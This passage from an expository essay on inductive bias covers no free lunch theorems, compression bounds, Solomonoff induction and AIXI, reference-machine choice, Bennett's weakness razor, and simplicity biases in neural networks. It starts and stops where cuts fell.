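Someone who tries $n$ random candidates and keeps the best will typically get one in about the top $1/n$ of the whole set. By Yudkowsky's measure, that is about $\log_2 n$ bits of optimisation power (the exact average is a little under one bit more). A thousand tries give about 10 bits, and a million give about 20. After 459 tries, the chance of having found at least one of the best 1% of candidates is 99%, whether there are ten thousand candidates or too many to list.

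None of this requires generalisation, because the searcher does not predict how good an untried candidate will be, and the results of one try do not affect the choice of the next. Thomas English contrasts this kind of search with learning in *Optimization Is Easy and Learning Is Hard In the Typical Function*. Almost all functions are highly random, so a learner that correctly guesses their values has succeeded essentially by accident. A search method only has to come across a good value, without guessing it beforehand, and good values are scattered throughout a random function.

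The most extreme claim about optimisers, that one can have no inductive bias at all, is true of blind search. But each extra bit of optimisation power doubles the number of tries a blind search needs. Reaching 30 bits takes about a billion tries, or 12 days at a thousand tries a second, which may be acceptable. Reaching 60 bits at the same speed takes 36 million years. An imaginary navigation app with 20 bits of optimisation power examined only 1,000 routes, which would have given a blind searcher about 10 bits. The other 10 came from the app's assumptions about roads.

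Blind trial also works only where the searcher can score every candidate it tries. The app cannot drive each route before recommending one, so it scores routes by their forecast times, which are generalised from past trips. An engineer cannot build a hundred bridges to see which stay up. Natural selection comes closer to meeting this condition, because each organism's life is its own trial. But a gene variant that succeeded in the last century helps the next generation only if conditions remain similar. Whenever we choose something because it scored well and then use it on another occasion, we face Hume's problem again.

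### Learning the bias from experience

The obvious solution is to learn the inductive bias as well. People draw on problems they have already solved when they face a new one, and a machine could do the same. Utgoff and Mitchell proposed a version of this idea in 1982, a framework in which a program extends its own language when it cannot describe a concept.

Ebtekar and colleagues show that the counting argument also applies one level up. Suppose a learner has found the complete function in each of 1,000 problems of the 19-element kind, and every one was a straight line. Without an inductive bias, this gives it no reason to expect a straight line in problem 1,001. We can number the possible functions from 1 to $19^{19}$ and treat "which function does problem $i$ have?" as a single large function from problems to numbers. The learner has seen this function's values at 1,000 inputs and wants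 to know its value at another, and every answer is equally common among the possibilities that still fit. In general, with $N$ problems of which the learner has seen $m$, there are $k^{(N-m)n}$ possible continuations, and each of the $k^n$ functions comes next in exactly $k^{(N-m-1)n}$ of them. The same argument applies if we add another level of learning.

Evolution seems a more promising source of bias, since it has had billions of years and our earliest ancestors presumably knew very little. Ebtekar and colleagues test this idea with a toy model. In an infinite population, each creature's genes determine one function on the 19 elements. Each day there is an input $x$, and a creature survives only if its function outputs $x$. The inputs on the first three days are 4, 8 and 11. They ask whether the survivors are better on day four than their ancestors were on day one.

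If the original population contained all functions equally, one in 19 of the remaining creatures survives day four, the same fraction as on day one. Natural selection here does the same thing as Bayes' rule, removing the functions that fail and leaving the relative proportions of the rest unchanged.

A small departure from uniformity makes a great difference. Suppose one creature in 1,000 starts with the function $f(x)=x$ and the functions of the rest are uniformly distributed as before. All of these special creatures survive the first three days, but only one in 6,859 of the others does. By day four the special creatures make up about 87% of the population, and 88% of all creatures survive the day. Evolution has greatly strengthened a slight initial bias, but it could not have created a bias in a population that started with none.

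Ebtekar and colleagues think real evolution started with such a bias. Molecules can arrange themselves into simple computing machines, and functions that simple circuits can compute would have appeared more often than others, perhaps even in the primordial soup. This is a plausible account of how living things came to generalise, and it is consistent with the theorem because the initial bias came from physics and chemistry rather than from learning.

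Schurz has proposed another solution, which he calls *meta-induction*. If several forecasters predict tomorrow's weather, for example, a meta-inductivist gives most weight to those with the best records so far. Mathematicians have proved that suitable versions of this strategy will, in the long run, do almost as well as the best forecaster in the group, whatever the weather does. The proof assumes nothing about how the world works, and Schurz concludes that it solves Hume's problem.

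Wolpert accepts Schurz's mathematics but not his conclusion. The guarantee only compares the meta-inductivist with the available forecasters, so if they are all guessing, the meta-inductivist does about as well as a guesser. Averaged over all possible sequences of rain and shine, every strategy, including this one, is right half the time. The no free lunch theorems show that any two methods perform equally well on average, but one might still lose badly to the other on a few problems and win narrowly on a great many. Schurz's result is a "free lunch" of this kind. Wolpert adds that under the usual form of Bayesian decision theory it gives no reason to prefer one method over another. It may still give someone who dreads doing much worse than an available expert a good reason to hedge, but it does not show that the future will resemble the past.

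### The reply that real problems are not random

Machine learning works, and most researchers who discuss the theorems conclude that the uniform average is the wrong one to use. It weights every possible function equally, and nearly all of them are patternless noise.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, make this precise with a no free lunch theorem of their own. Take a dataset of $n$ items, and label each at random with one of $C$ classes. A classifier $p$ assigns probabilities to the possible labels of each item. Its *cross entropy*, CE, is the average of minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label. Lower is better, and a classifier that treats all the classes as equally likely scores $\ln C$. The theorem is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier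 satisfies

$$\frac{n\,(\ln C - \mathrm{CE}(p))}{\ln 2} \le c + \log_2\frac{1}{\delta} + K(p) + 2\log_2 K(p).$$

The left side is the number of bits the classifier saves over the whole dataset, compared with treating all the classes as equally likely. On the right, $K(p)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the classifier, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it, and $c$ is a small constant that depends on the programming language.

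Suppose there are a million items and two classes, so that giving both classes equal probability scores 0.693. If we ignore $c$, a classifier with a program of 10,000 bits will almost certainly score no better than 0.686, even on the data it trained on, where Wolpert's theorem does not apply. To do much better, the program would have to be nearly as long as the list of labels, in which case it could store them.

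The proof uses compression. If a classifier predicts the labels better than chance, we can shorten the list of labels by writing down the classifier and then using short codes for the labels it predicts. But random lists hardly ever have a shorter description. Of all possible results of 1,000 coin tosses, at most one in 524,288 can be compressed by 20 bits or more. So random labels almost never have a good classifier of modest size for a learner to find.

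Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks to compress the labels of standard datasets far below the size that random labels would need. They therefore reject, with extremely high confidence, the hypothesis that the labels were drawn uniformly. They think the theorems' limits do not apply to real datasets because those datasets share structure.

Christian Igel and Marc Toussaint make a related argument about search in a 2003 abstract reproduced on Sewell's website. They say that all search methods perform equally well over a set of equally likely problems if and only if shuffling the costs among the candidates always gives another problem in the set. They argue that practical problems are unlikely to meet this condition. Route planning doesn't meet it, because two routes that differ by a single turning share most of their streets and usually take about the same time. If the times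 were shuffled at random, similar routes would no longer usually take similar times.

Compressibility alone is not always enough, though. Suppose a combination lock has a million settings and exactly one opens it. The full table of which settings work is extremely compressible, because 20 bits are enough to identify the one that does. If every setting is equally likely to be the right one, shuffling the settings gives another lock of the same kind, and every order of trying them takes about 500,000 tries on average. The website also quotes a 2001 result by Schumacher, Vose and Whitley that no-free-lunch results do not depend on whether the set of functions is compressible. Prediction is easy here, since someone who knows only that one setting works can say "it won't open" each time and be right 999,999 times in a million. This is the reverse of English's random functions, where searching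 is easy and predicting is hard.

### What the reply concedes

The reply gives good reason to think that we don't live in a world of random functions, but it doesn't show that a learner can generalise without an inductive bias. Its defenders mostly don't claim that it does. Goldblum and colleagues, for example, want learners whose biases match the structure of real data.

Knowing that the world is not uniform doesn't tell us which learner to use. Wolpert and Macready argue that in search, structure in a problem helps only if someone knows what the structure is and builds it into the algorithm. Wolpert extends the point to priors. If algorithm A beats algorithm B under some ways of assigning probabilities to functions, it must do correspondingly worse under all the others. He therefore treats the uniform average as a tool for comparing algorithms, and rejects the common reading of the theorems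 as a claim about a universe where every function is equally likely. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) notes that the original theorem no longer holds if we know that the distribution has low Rényi entropy, meaning roughly that its probability is concentrated on fairly few possibilities, but it also proves a version for uneven distributions.

Hume's problem also arises here. Goldblum and colleagues compressed datasets that already exist. To conclude that the next one will be compressible too, we have to generalise from past problems to a new one, and the theorem about learning from past problems applies to that step. Nearly everyone is willing to generalise in this way, and it would be hard to live without doing so, but that willingness is an inductive bias that doesn't come from the data.

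The reply does challenge a common argument for specialised learners. Engineers often cite the no free lunch theorems to argue that each field needs its own carefully designed method. But if data about traffic, photographs and airline delays all tend to have short descriptions, one general preference for short descriptions might work for all of them. An optimiser would still need a bias, but it might not need one specific to any domain.

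*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues that the preference for simpler models is "a special and substantive assumption about what models are good", not a neutral rule of method. The philosopher Eddy Chen defends the preference for simplicity as a basic principle of reasoning, proposing that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature. But a basic principle is still a starting assumption, which the learning theorists said a learner must have.

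The preference for simplicity also depends on a choice of language, as it did when Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of explanations for behaviour. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that *any* prior counts as a preference for simplicity in some language, because we can design a code that gives the shortest names to the hypotheses with the highest prior probability. In a language with a one-letter name for $f_2$ and no short way to write $x$, the strange cubic is the simple hypothesis, and a learner that prefers simplicity will predict that $f(0)=9$. Even Solomonoff induction, which considers every possible program and gives more weight to the shorter ones, needs a language in which to measure their length.

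## Universal induction: how weak a bias can be

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, considers every program, so it rules out no pattern a computer could produce. Its preference for shorter programs is probably the weakest inductive bias anyone has worked out in detail.

The measure of simplicity is again Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a string. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity because one line of code can print it, whereas a record of a million coin tosses almost always has a complexity of about a million bits. Every finite string has finite complexity, since a program can always contain the whole string and print it.

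### Every program as an expert

Solomonoff's learner receives a sequence of bits one at a time and, before each bit, gives the probability that it will be 1. Using bits restricts the learner little, since computers already store text, pictures and traffic records as bits.

We can think of each program as an expert with its own forecasts. A program of $\ell$ bits gets a starting weight of $2^{-\ell}$, the chance of producing it with $\ell$ coin tosses. The weights add up to at most 1 if no program is the beginning of another. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a short guide to the field, traces the method to Occam's razor and to Epicurus, who advised keeping every explanation that fits the evidence.

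To find the learner's probability for a string $x$, we add up the weights of all the programs whose output starts with $x$:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

Here $U$ is the *reference machine*, an idealised computer that can run any program, and $x*$ stands for any string that begins with $x$. The probability that the next bit is 1 is $M(x1)/M(x)$. This division is Bayes' rule, because both sums exclude programs that got an earlier bit wrong.

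Suppose for simplicity that there are only three programs, and the learner has seen ten zeros.

| Program | Length | Starting weight | Weight after ten zeros | Share of the total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Zeros for ever | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 1/1,024 | 99.5% |
| Ten zeros, then ones for ever | 20 bits | 1/1,048,576 | 1/1,048,576 | 0.1% |
| A fair coin toss each time | 8 bits | 1/256 | 1/262,144 | 0.4% |

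The coin-tossing program starts with four times the weight of "zeros for ever", but it gave ten zeros in a row a probability of only 1/1,024, so its weight is multiplied by that probability. (In the formula for $M$, it counts as a family of longer programs, each containing its own list of tosses.) The learner now gives another zero a probability of about 99.7%. As with the odd rule about three special Mondays, the first two programs fit the data equally well, and the learner gives more weight to "zeros for ever" only because it is ten bits shorter.

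### What a 100-bit program costs

We can score these forecasts by their *log loss*, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the bit that occurred. The loss is zero if the forecaster was certain and right, 1 bit if it gave what happened probability 1/2, and 3 bits if it gave it probability 1/8.

Let $w$ be an expert's starting weight and $\nu(x)$ the probability it gives to the whole sequence $x$. The learner's own probability, $\xi(x)$, is a weighted sum over all the experts, so it is at least as large as this one expert's contribution, $w\,\nu(x)$. Taking logarithms gives

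$$\underbrace{-\log_2 \xi(x)}_{\text{learner's loss}} \;-\; \underbrace{\left(-\log_2 \nu(x)\right)}_{\text{expert's loss}} \;\le\; \log_2\frac{1}{w}.$$

A program of 100 bits has a weight of $2^{-100}$, or less than one in $10^{30}$. The learner's total loss exceeds that program's by at most the negative base-2 logarithm of this weight, which is only 100 bits, however long the sequence. If the program predicts perfectly, the learner can give the correct bit a probability of one half or less at most 100 times, because each such occasion adds at least 1 bit of loss. Over a million predictions, the extra loss averages at most 0.0001 bits per prediction.

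The bound guarantees little about early predictions. Someone who always assigns a probability of one half also loses 100 bits over the first 100 predictions, so the learner may have done no better than that by then. And if the best expert is a forecasting system with a billion bits of code, the learner may need a very long time to catch up.

The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the data. Like the guarantee for Schurz's meta-inductivist, it compares the learner only with its experts, so it does not conflict with the no free lunch theorems.

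Another theorem shows that if a computable process generates the data, the learner's forecasts converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. Sterkenburg points out in *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) that computability is itself an inductive assumption, though a very general one. He quotes the statistician Mark Schervish, who remarked that, as far as he knew, nature was not subject to the same computability restrictions as statisticians.

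### Adding a goal

Unlike a forecaster, an optimiser has to act. Hutter's agent AIXI combines Solomonoff's prior with a reward to maximise. At each step it takes an action and receives an observation and a reward.

AIXI considers every program that would have reproduced its history so far, given the actions it took. It runs each one forward to see what rewards would follow from each possible plan, and gives the forecasts of shorter programs more weight. Then it takes the first action of the best plan, where a plan can depend on what the agent observes along the way. In symbols, its action at step $k$ is

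$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,(r_k+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)},$$

where $a$, $o$ and $r$ are actions, observations and rewards, $m$ is the last step the agent cares about, and $q$ is a program that might be running the world.

The final sum, weighted by $2^{-\ell(q)}$, is the prior. The bracket $(r_k+\cdots+r_m)$ is the reward. The alternating maxima and sums represent planning, in which the agent chooses its actions but must average over the world's possible responses. As *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) explains, AIXI learns by eliminating programs that no longer fit its history.

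Suppose that AIXI has one step left and only two programs still fit its observations. Under the 10-bit program, going left gives a reward of 1 and going right gives 0. Under the 12-bit program, the rewards are swapped. Going left scores $2^{-10}$, or 4/4,096, and going right scores $2^{-12}$, or 1/4,096, so AIXI goes left. If we cut the reward on the left from 1 to 0.2, going left scores only 0.8/4,096 and AIXI goes right, even though the weights it gives the two programs haven't changed.

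We can also replace the reward. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes the agent with a general utility function; AIXI is the special case in which utility equals reward. A forum post, *responses to all criticisms of aixi*, calls the reward-seeking version "a product of its time" and says that a wide range of other utility functions would work. The goal and the inductive bias are therefore separate parts of this design, and an engineer can change either without changing the other.

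*One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* argues that AIXI could learn any learnable task, and probably better than any other "unbiased" agent. The word "unbiased" matters because agents with suitable built-in knowledge can beat AIXI in our particular world. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* notes that nobody would want to ride in a self-driving car operated by AIXI, although Google's driving software would do worse than AIXI at anything other than driving. However, AIXI is not quite unbiased either.

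### Choosing the machine

A program's length depends on the language it is written in, but the *invariance theorem* limits how much this matters. If a 1,000-bit interpreter lets machine $U$ run programs written for machine $V$, then no string's complexity on $U$ is more than 1,000 bits greater than on $V$. The total loss of a forecaster that uses $U$ is therefore at most about 1,000 bits greater than that of one that uses $V$, however long they both keep predicting.

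Sterkenburg explains that it matters whether we choose the machines or the data first. The difference in complexity per bit of data between two fixed machines shrinks towards zero as the data grow. But if we fix the data and then choose the machines, the difference can be as large as we like. Anyone making a forecast is in the second position, because they have a finite record and must decide how to measure simplicity.

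If the three-program example used a machine on which "ten zeros, then ones for ever" takes 10 bits and "zeros for ever" takes 20, the learner would give a *one* a probability of 99.7% after seeing ten zeros. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, calls such machines "gruesome", after the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented colour *grue*. An emerald is grue if it has been observed and is green, or has not been observed and is blue. Every emerald seen so far has been both green and grue, and a gruesome machine makes "all emeralds are grue" a shorter hypothesis than "all emeralds are green". Neth concludes that Solomonoff's method gives no reason to expect the next emerald to be green.

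Ebtekar and colleagues add that, for sequences of any fixed length, we can find a universal prior with whatever distribution we want. They had already observed that any prior counts as a preference for simplicity in some language. *The Wrong Razor* (2026) makes this precise for a finite set of hypotheses with nonzero probabilities, where a suitable code reproduces the prior to within a factor of two. For example, a hypothesis with a prior probability of 0.3 can have a two-bit name, which corresponds to a weight of 0.25. The two values differ because a name's length must be rounded up to a whole number of bits. This adds less than one bit, so the weight falls by less than half.

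It would help if one machine were clearly more natural than the rest. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to find one by asking how easily universal machines simulate each other, but the probability distribution he was looking for does not exist. We could also require a machine that a standard computer can simulate with a short program, but then we would have to choose the standard computer.

### An agent that never finds out

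A forecaster with a bad reference machine still learns when it is wrong, because it sees the next bit whatever it predicted, but an agent sees only the consequences of the actions it takes. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses this difference to show that a bad reference machine can make AIXI perform badly forever.

They start with any computable rule of behaviour, which we can call the dogma. They imagine an environment that behaves normally while the agent obeys the dogma, but gives no more reward once the agent disobeys. They then choose a reference machine that gives this environment a very large weight. The machine is still universal, and every other computable environment keeps some weight.

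Suppose the punishing environment has 10/11 of the total weight and an ordinary universal mixture has the remaining 1/11. If we scale future rewards to lie between 0 and 1, disobedience can be worth at most 1/11, or about 0.09, even if it would earn the maximum reward under the ordinary mixture. AIXI therefore obeys as long as it expects obedience to bring more than 0.1. Experience cannot change the relative weights, which stay at ten to one, because the punishing environment and the ordinary mixture make identical predictions for an agent that obeys.

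For example, suppose AIXI gets a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and the dogma is a policy that gets every third bit right. AIXI will follow the dogma and get an average reward of 1/3 per bit, whereas guessing at random would get about 1/2. AIXI correctly predicts the reward it will get by following the dogma, and is wrong only about what would happen if it tried something else.

Leike and Hutter estimate that ordinary programs need only about four extra bits to run on the bad machine in this example, so a bad machine need not be an especially awkward computer. But the problem depends on the agent caring about the future. If AIXI looks only one step ahead, it predicts sequences well, because a threat about later rewards doesn't affect it.

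Another of Leike and Hutter's machines makes AIXI indifferent to all its actions. The agent lives for $m$ steps and has two buttons. Every program on this machine starts with an $m$-bit key that determines, for each step, whether the buttons are swapped. All the keys are the same length and so have the same weight, which means that pressing either button has the same expected result at every step. Leike and Hutter regard this machine as unnatural, partly because even its shortest program has more bits than the agent's life has steps.

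The obvious remedy is to make the agent explore. Tor Lattimore designed a variant called BayesExp, whose average performance approaches the best possible whatever the reference machine. But BayesExp sometimes has to take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It can also meet the standard of optimality by falling into a trap, since every policy is equally good for an agent that can't escape. Leike and Hutter conclude that without an addition such as exploration, AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, in which the reference machine determines which behaviour counts as best.

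### Why nobody can run it

No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly. A short program that has printed nothing for a year might print the right string tomorrow or run silently for ever, and no general procedure can tell which. This is a form of Alan Turing's halting problem, which also prevents us from computing Kolmogorov complexity.

Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that the difficulty affects every universal forecaster, not only Solomonoff's. For any forecaster that a computer can run, a program can run it and write a sequence that it predicts badly. At each step, the program computes the forecaster's probability that the next bit will be 1, then writes 0 if that probability is at least one half and 1 otherwise. If the forecaster always assigns one half, for example, the sequence is all zeros. The forecaster never gives the correct bit a probability above one half, so it loses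 at least 1 bit at every step, while the program that writes the sequence loses nothing.

Every forecaster we can run therefore misses some computable pattern. Only a learner that nobody can build could have a fully universal bias, so any real learner must have a more restrictive one.

Engineers can approximate Solomonoff induction by running many programs for a limited time. If they keep extending the limit, the estimated probabilities eventually converge to the right values, but engineers can never be sure how close the estimates are. The estimate of $M(x)$ can only rise as more programs produce their output, but a forecast is the ratio of two such estimates, so its error may grow before it shrinks.

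### The view from a vantage point

Ebtekar and colleagues accept that there is no absolute measure of simplicity. In their 2026 paper they replace it with *accessibility*, meaning how short a set of directions a learner needs to obtain something. In their example, we can specify the text of *Hamlet* by writing out the whole play, giving a compressed file, giving a command that downloads it, or writing "Text of Hamlet" for a reader who knows where to find a copy. The right measure of length depends on what the reader already has, which they call an *information vantage point*.

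Mathematically, the vantage point is an endless string $q$ that programs can consult, such as a snapshot of the World Wide Web. $M^q(x)$ is the probability that a random program with access to $q$ produces output starting with $x$. Because $q$ contains the programming languages we already use, a program can switch to one with a short command. This makes the choice of reference machine matter much less.

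Their Theorem 3 compares this learner with any rival forecaster $\mu_p$, where $p$ is the rival's code and any data stored in it. It uses a measure of what $p$ adds to $q$:

$$MI^q(p:x) = \log_2\frac{1}{M^q(x)} - \log_2\frac{1}{M^{p\oplus q}(x)}.$$

This is the number of bits that the learner would save in predicting $x$ if it could read $p$ as well as $q$. If $L$ stands for total log loss, the theorem says that

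$$L(M^q,x) - L(\mu_p,x) \;\le\; MI^q(p:x) - MI^p(q:x) \;\le\; MI^q(p:x),$$

apart from a constant that depends only on the reference machine.

Suppose that $x$ is next year's traffic data, $q$ is everything we can look up, and a rival firm has its own road sensors. Predicting the traffic takes 600,000 bits from our information, 595,000 from the firm's, and 590,000 from both together. The firm's code and data would save us 10,000 bits, and ours would save the firm 5,000. By the theorem, the firm can beat us by at most 5,000 bits, plus the constant.

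The proof uses a universal learner that can read $p$. This learner includes the rival among its experts, so the rival cannot do much better than the learner. The rest of the gap comes from the difference between having $p$ and having $q$.

The theorem improves on the older bound, which depended on the length of the rival's program. A forecaster that contains an endless list of random numbers has an infinitely long description, so the older bound places no limit on how far it can beat the learner. But the random numbers contain no information about the traffic, so $MI^q(p:x)$ is small. To beat the learner by a wide margin, a rival has to contain information about the data that the learner lacks. Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that no short program can create such information from nothing.

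This is a good answer to the worry about choosing the wrong programming language, but it does not remove the bias. Ebtekar and colleagues say that $M^q$ might predict badly, and promise only that no realistic alternative would do much better. How well it predicts now depends on what is in $q$ and how easily the learner can find it. A library containing every possible 410-page book, for example, would be useless, because the directions to a particular book would be as long as its text. The learner is also still impossible to compute. Nor does the theorem by itself free AIXI from a dogma, because it concerns prediction, and an AIXI that obeys the dogma already predicts its own experience well.

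### Doubts about the razor

Sterkenburg questions whether the preference for short programs helps explain why universal induction succeeds. The proof of the bound on losses requires every expert to have some weight, but it doesn't require shorter programs to have more. We can also describe exactly the same family of universal priors without mentioning length, as mixtures with any computable set of positive weights. If the priors succeed because they include every expert, their success is no evidence for Occam's razor.

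Sterkenburg is also sceptical of Solomonoff's suggestion that the method can serve as a "gold standard" for practical systems to approximate. For any forecaster that runs on a computer, we can design a reference machine and a time limit that make it count as an approximation. Advice to get closer to the ideal therefore doesn't rule out any such forecaster unless someone first argues for a particular machine, which means arguing for a particular inductive bias. He thinks researchers would do better to work out which biases their algorithms have and when those biases are appropriate.

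Neth objects that two common defences of Solomonoff's method conflict. Defenders often say that the choice of machine doesn't matter because any two Solomonoff priors almost certainly converge as the data accumulate. They also say that we can use computable approximations. But by Putnam's argument, each approximation gives zero probability to some computable sequence, and two approximations may exclude different ones. If they do, convergence can fail, and at least one of them must give some probability to the two moving towards complete disagreement as the same evidence accumulates. We could allow only approximations that exclude the same sequences, but that would be a substantial assumption about the world, which the method was meant to avoid.

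A separate defence of the razor comes from learning theory, which shows that an algorithm that finds a short hypothesis fitting enough examples will probably be approximately right about new ones. The philosopher Daniel Herrmann argued in 2020 that this does not justify a belief in simplicity. *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* replies that such algorithms are "a pragmatic base for practical algorithms", not a failed justification of the razor. That seems fair, because the theorems rely on short hypotheses being few, and any other equally small set chosen in advance would give the same protection against accidental fits.

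### Weakness instead of shortness

The computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett wants to replace Occam's razor. In *Computable Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), he attributes AIXI's trouble to the reference machine's position as an interpreter between the agent and the world, where it can distort what counts as success. He argues that a theory of intelligence should describe the agent as part of the world and judge hypotheses by what they permit rather than how they are written.

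In *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*, Bennett (2023) defines the *weakness* of a hypothesis as the number of possible outcomes it is compatible with. For example, "all things are blue crabs" is short but very far from weak. His own razor is that "explanations should be no more specific than necessary."

The same paper gives a small case in which the shorter of two hypotheses is not the weaker one. There are six possible outcomes, and both hypotheses fit the examples so far. The first has one condition and allows two outcomes. The second has two conditions and allows four. A learner that prefers short hypotheses picks the first, and one that prefers weak hypotheses picks the second.

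Three of the six outcomes belong to situations the learner has not met. A future task might require any combination of these three, which makes $2^3 = 8$ possibilities. The weaker hypothesis allows two of the new outcomes, so it generalises to $2^2 = 4$ of the possibilities. The shorter one allows none, so it generalises only if the task requires nothing new. If all eight possibilities are equally likely, the weaker hypothesis has a 1/2 chance of generalising and the shorter one has a 1/8 chance. Bennett proves that whenever tasks are uniformly distributed, choosing the weakest hypothesis that fits gives the best chance of generalising. A computer can also find that hypothesis if the vocabulary is finite.

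He tested the idea on binary addition and multiplication. Each problem had 16 possible inputs, and he gave a program worked examples for some of them. The program then formed the weakest rule and the shortest rule that fitted those examples. The table shows how often each rule got all 16 cases right.

| Examples seen | Addition, weakest | Addition, shortest | Multiplication, weakest | Multiplication, shortest |
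|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 | 11% | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 10 | 27% | 13% | 16% | 8% |
| 14 | 68% | 24% | 46% | 21% |

The weakest rule did better in every comparison, at 1.1 to 5 times the rate of the shortest. The factor of five comes from comparing 5% with 1%, both low and uncertain rates, and the difference for addition with six examples is well within the margin of error. The results with 14 examples are more convincing, but these are very small problems, and they do not show how the two rules would compare on photographs or traffic.

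If shortness doesn't make a hypothesis good, something else must explain why simple theories so often work. Bennett (2024), in *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, suggests that useful vocabularies give short names to weak statements. Natural selection favours creatures that can cope with many situations using few resources, so they come to express widely applicable constraints briefly. On this account, simplicity correlates with success but doesn't cause it. He also shows that if a language had a word for every possible fact, every hypothesis would be one word long, and simplicity could not distinguish between them.

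Bennett's theorem still depends on an inductive bias, the assumption that all tasks are equally likely. He defends it on the grounds that the environment is impartial between goals. But impartiality doesn't determine which things should be treated as equally likely. In the earlier example with patterns of four bits, giving equal probability to each pattern led to different predictions from giving equal probability to each number of ones. Bennett acknowledges in the 2023 paper that another rule may beat weakness on particular sets of tasks.

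Weakness also depends on the vocabulary, since we have to know which outcomes to count. *The Wrong Razor* replies that once we fix the agent's "embodied state", weakness, unlike shortness, stays the same however we encode the hypotheses. On this view, the agent's body determines which distinctions the agent can make, so the body plays part of the role that the reference machine plays in Solomonoff's theory.

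## The biases of neural networks and game-playing systems

Neural networks, unlike Solomonoff induction, can be run on a computer, and they generalise well from photographs, games and text. They must therefore have an inductive bias, although their designers seldom write it down as a prior.

A *neural network* is a function with many adjustable numbers, called *weights*. Its simple units are arranged in layers, and each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and applies a fixed rule to the total. During training, an algorithm gradually changes the weights to reduce the network's errors on a set of examples. Bias can enter through the *architecture* (the pattern of connections between units), the way weight settings correspond to functions, the training algorithm and the data.

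### Image networks and tables

A *convolutional network*, long the usual design for recognising images, applies the same small group of weights at every position in a picture. A layer that turns one grid of 28 × 28 pixels into another of the same size needs 784 × 784 = 614,656 weights if every unit has its own connection to every pixel, but only nine if it is convolutional and looks at patches of 3 × 3 pixels. Whatever the convolutional layer learns about an edge in one corner also applies to the rest of the picture. However, except near the borders, it cannot treat two identical patches differently according to their position.

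This bias suits photographs, but Goldblum and colleagues tested it on data it doesn't suit. They took tables from several fields, including advertising clicks and airline delays, and turned each row into a small image with one feature per pixel. Neighbouring pixels had no special connection. They then trained a nine-layer convolutional network to predict each row's label, and it still performed well on rows it had not seen.

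They attribute this to a second, more general bias towards simple functions, and support the explanation with a bound on the network's error. Let $\hat R(h)$ be the error of a trained network $h$ on its $n$ training examples, $R(h)$ its expected error on new ones, and $K$ the length in bits of a complete description of the network. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{K \ln 2 + \ln (1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

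For example, if a network trained on 100,000 rows compresses to 1,000 bits, we can be 95% confident that its error on new rows is at most 5.9 percentage points above its training error. At 10,000 bits, the margin grows to 18.6 points. Goldblum and colleagues found that the bound for the real tables came close to the error they measured, so the network's short description accounted for most of its success.

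Some of that shortness came from the experimenters, who made the networks compressible by letting training move the weights in only 250 to 2,000 directions and then rounding the results. Such a small space still contained a good predictor of airline delays, which is informative. But the experimenters did not compare the networks with methods designed for tables, and convolution may have reduced their accuracy somewhat.

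### Simplicity from random weights

Goldblum and colleagues also looked for a preference for simplicity in GPT-3, a language model from 2020. A *language model* is a network that gives a probability to each possible next piece of a text. They generated number sequences from arithmetic expressions that used addition, multiplication, whole-number division, the number 2 and the position $i$ in the sequence. The expression $(2+i) \times i$, for example, gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. They measured a sequence's complexity by the shortest expression that produces it.

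GPT-3 gave sequences exponentially lower probability as their complexity rose, much as Solomonoff's prior does. The largest version, with 175 billion weights, gave simple sequences more probability than much smaller versions did.

GPT-3 might have picked up this preference from its training text, which presumably contained many simple sequences. So the researchers tested untrained versions of an earlier model, GPT-2, with random weights. Each network generated a string of ten binary digits, and the complexity of a string was the length of the shortest block that produces it by repetition. Only two of the 1,024 possible strings, all zeros and all ones, have complexity 1, so coin tosses would produce one of them with a probability of 1 in 512. The untrained networks favoured such repetitive strings, and a string's probability again fell exponentially with its complexity. Trained versions of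 GPT-2 favoured them even more strongly.

An untrained network can therefore predict the next symbol of a simple string better than chance. This doesn't contradict Wolpert's theorem, because the network does correspondingly worse on complicated strings.

In *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) proved that random weights favour some functions over others when a learner uses *guess and check*. The learner draws all the weights at random, tests the network on the training examples, and repeats this until a network gets every example right. The proof assumes that some narrow network, with few units in each layer, computes the true function.

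The mechanism is redundancy. A wide network can compute the same function as a narrow one by copying the narrow network's units and setting the output weights of its remaining units to zero. The input weights of those spare units can take any values without changing the result. A function that needs few units therefore corresponds to a huge number of settings of the wide network's weights, while a function that needs every unit may correspond to very few.

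Suppose a network has 10 inputs, 100 hidden units and one output, and each weight can take one of four values. It has 1,100 weights, which take 2,200 bits to specify. If a network with only two hidden units computes the true function, a random wide network will match it whenever 20 input weights and 100 output weights have the right values. That is 120 weights, or 240 bits, so the probability of a match is at least $2^{-240}$, far greater than the $2^{-2200}$ probability of any one setting of all the weights.

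If $\tilde p$ is the probability that a random network computes the true function, then guess and check will, with probability at least $1-\delta$, find a network with an error below $\varepsilon$ once the number of examples exceeds

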